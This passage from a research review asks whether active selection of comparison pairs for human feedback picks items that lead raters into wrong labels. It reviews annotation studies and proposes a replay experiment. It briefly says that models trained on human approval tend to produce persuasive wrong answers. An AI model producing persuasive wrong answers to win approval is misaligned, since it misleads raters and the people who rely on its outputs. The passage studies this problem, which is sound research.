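| 12% | 74.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 62.4% |

In Rehbein and Ruppenhofer's experiments, active selection did better than random selection with 30% random errors but worse with about 20% one-directional errors. They used a single random-selection baseline for both kinds of error, so part of the gap could come from the kind of error rather than from how the rule chose sentences.

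They also counted the wrong labels in one run with one-directional errors at the 10% setting. Of the 1,200 sentences active selection had picked, 93 (7.8%) had wrong labels, compared with 8.6% of the whole pool. So it hadn't favored wrong labels, but it had taken 60% of the pool, which limited how far its error rate could rise above the pool's.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found in simulations that active querying could still beat random querying when answers were noisy. When the preferences themselves changed, active querying did better only if the changes were small.

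### Tests with human raters

A literature search found no experiment in which researchers had people compare AI outputs on questions with known right answers and counted the wrong choices under each selection rule. The closest tests with people mostly involve marking up text.

In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker had two astrophysics students label the same 1,000 random sentences, marking items such as telescope names and types of star. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how much two models disagreed about them, the order in which an active rule would choose them. The students agreed less on sentences near the top of the ranking and took longer per word to label them. The correlations were weak, at most about 0.15 in size. In a separate live test, active selection still needed 38.5% fewer words of labelled text to reach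 the same performance.

This suggests that active rules pick harder cases, but agreement is the wrong measure for detecting systematic errors because both students would count as agreeing if they made the same mistake.

In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* (Chen, Lask and colleagues, 2017), two nurses marked medical problems, treatments and tests in clinical notes, and the researchers checked the labels against reference answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, label quality was 0.82 and 0.81 with random sentences, and 0.83 and 0.82 with actively chosen ones. The chosen sentences took longer to label, which offset much of the benefit of active selection.

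That is the best direct evidence that active selection doesn't have to produce more wrong labels. But both nurses labeled the randomly chosen sentences first and the actively selected ones a week later, so practice could have hidden a drop in quality. Clinical notes also aren't written to win a rater's approval.

*The Practical Challenges of Active Learning* (2019) describes another way labels can be wrong together. In its live test of marking word breaks in Thai text, a rule change partway through altered labels in 40% of the sentences already done. More or better raters might not have helped, because they would all have followed the old rules.

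The most relevant observation about comparisons comes from a robotics paper, *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022). It reports that when real people judged the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, the two options often looked identical. The researchers let people skip difficult pairs and added more random ones. This supports the concern that active querying picks hard pairs. But people who see no difference will probably guess, which is less harmful than most of them choosing the same wrong option.

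### Counting wrong labels under each rule

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether active querying picks pairs that easily fool raters. People would judge a whole pool of pairs once, and researchers would then replay each selection rule on those judgments. The pool would need about 1,000 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, which could come from reading questions with answer keys or programs with full test suites. Some of the wrong answers should come from models trained on human approval, because those are the most likely to be persuasive.

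With five raters per pair and five minutes per comparison, the judging would take about 417 hours. Replaying more rules would take no extra rater time. The researchers could test random selection, a near-tie rule, a disagreement rule, a search for the winner and a contrast rule, and for each one measure:

- the share of wrong labels
- how often it picked pairs that most raters got wrong, and how this changed as the reward model learned
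- the reward model's accuracy on new pairs with known answers, with ordinary and misleading pairs counted separately

They could also use Uy's control and train a reward model on random pairs with the same number of wrong labels. If that model did just as well, the number of errors would matter more than which pairs were mislabeled.

A replay can't include answers that a language model would write later in training, so a live test would still be useful. Detecting a rise in the share of wrong labels from 16% to 31% would take about 120 comparisons per rule, or 50 hours of rater time for five rules. Detecting a rise from 16% to 20% would take about 1,400 per rule, or roughly 600 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' human study. Both estimates assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

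Accuracy on misleading pairs would be the most important result, because a rule can have a low share of wrong labels simply by no longer selecting the pairs that fool people.
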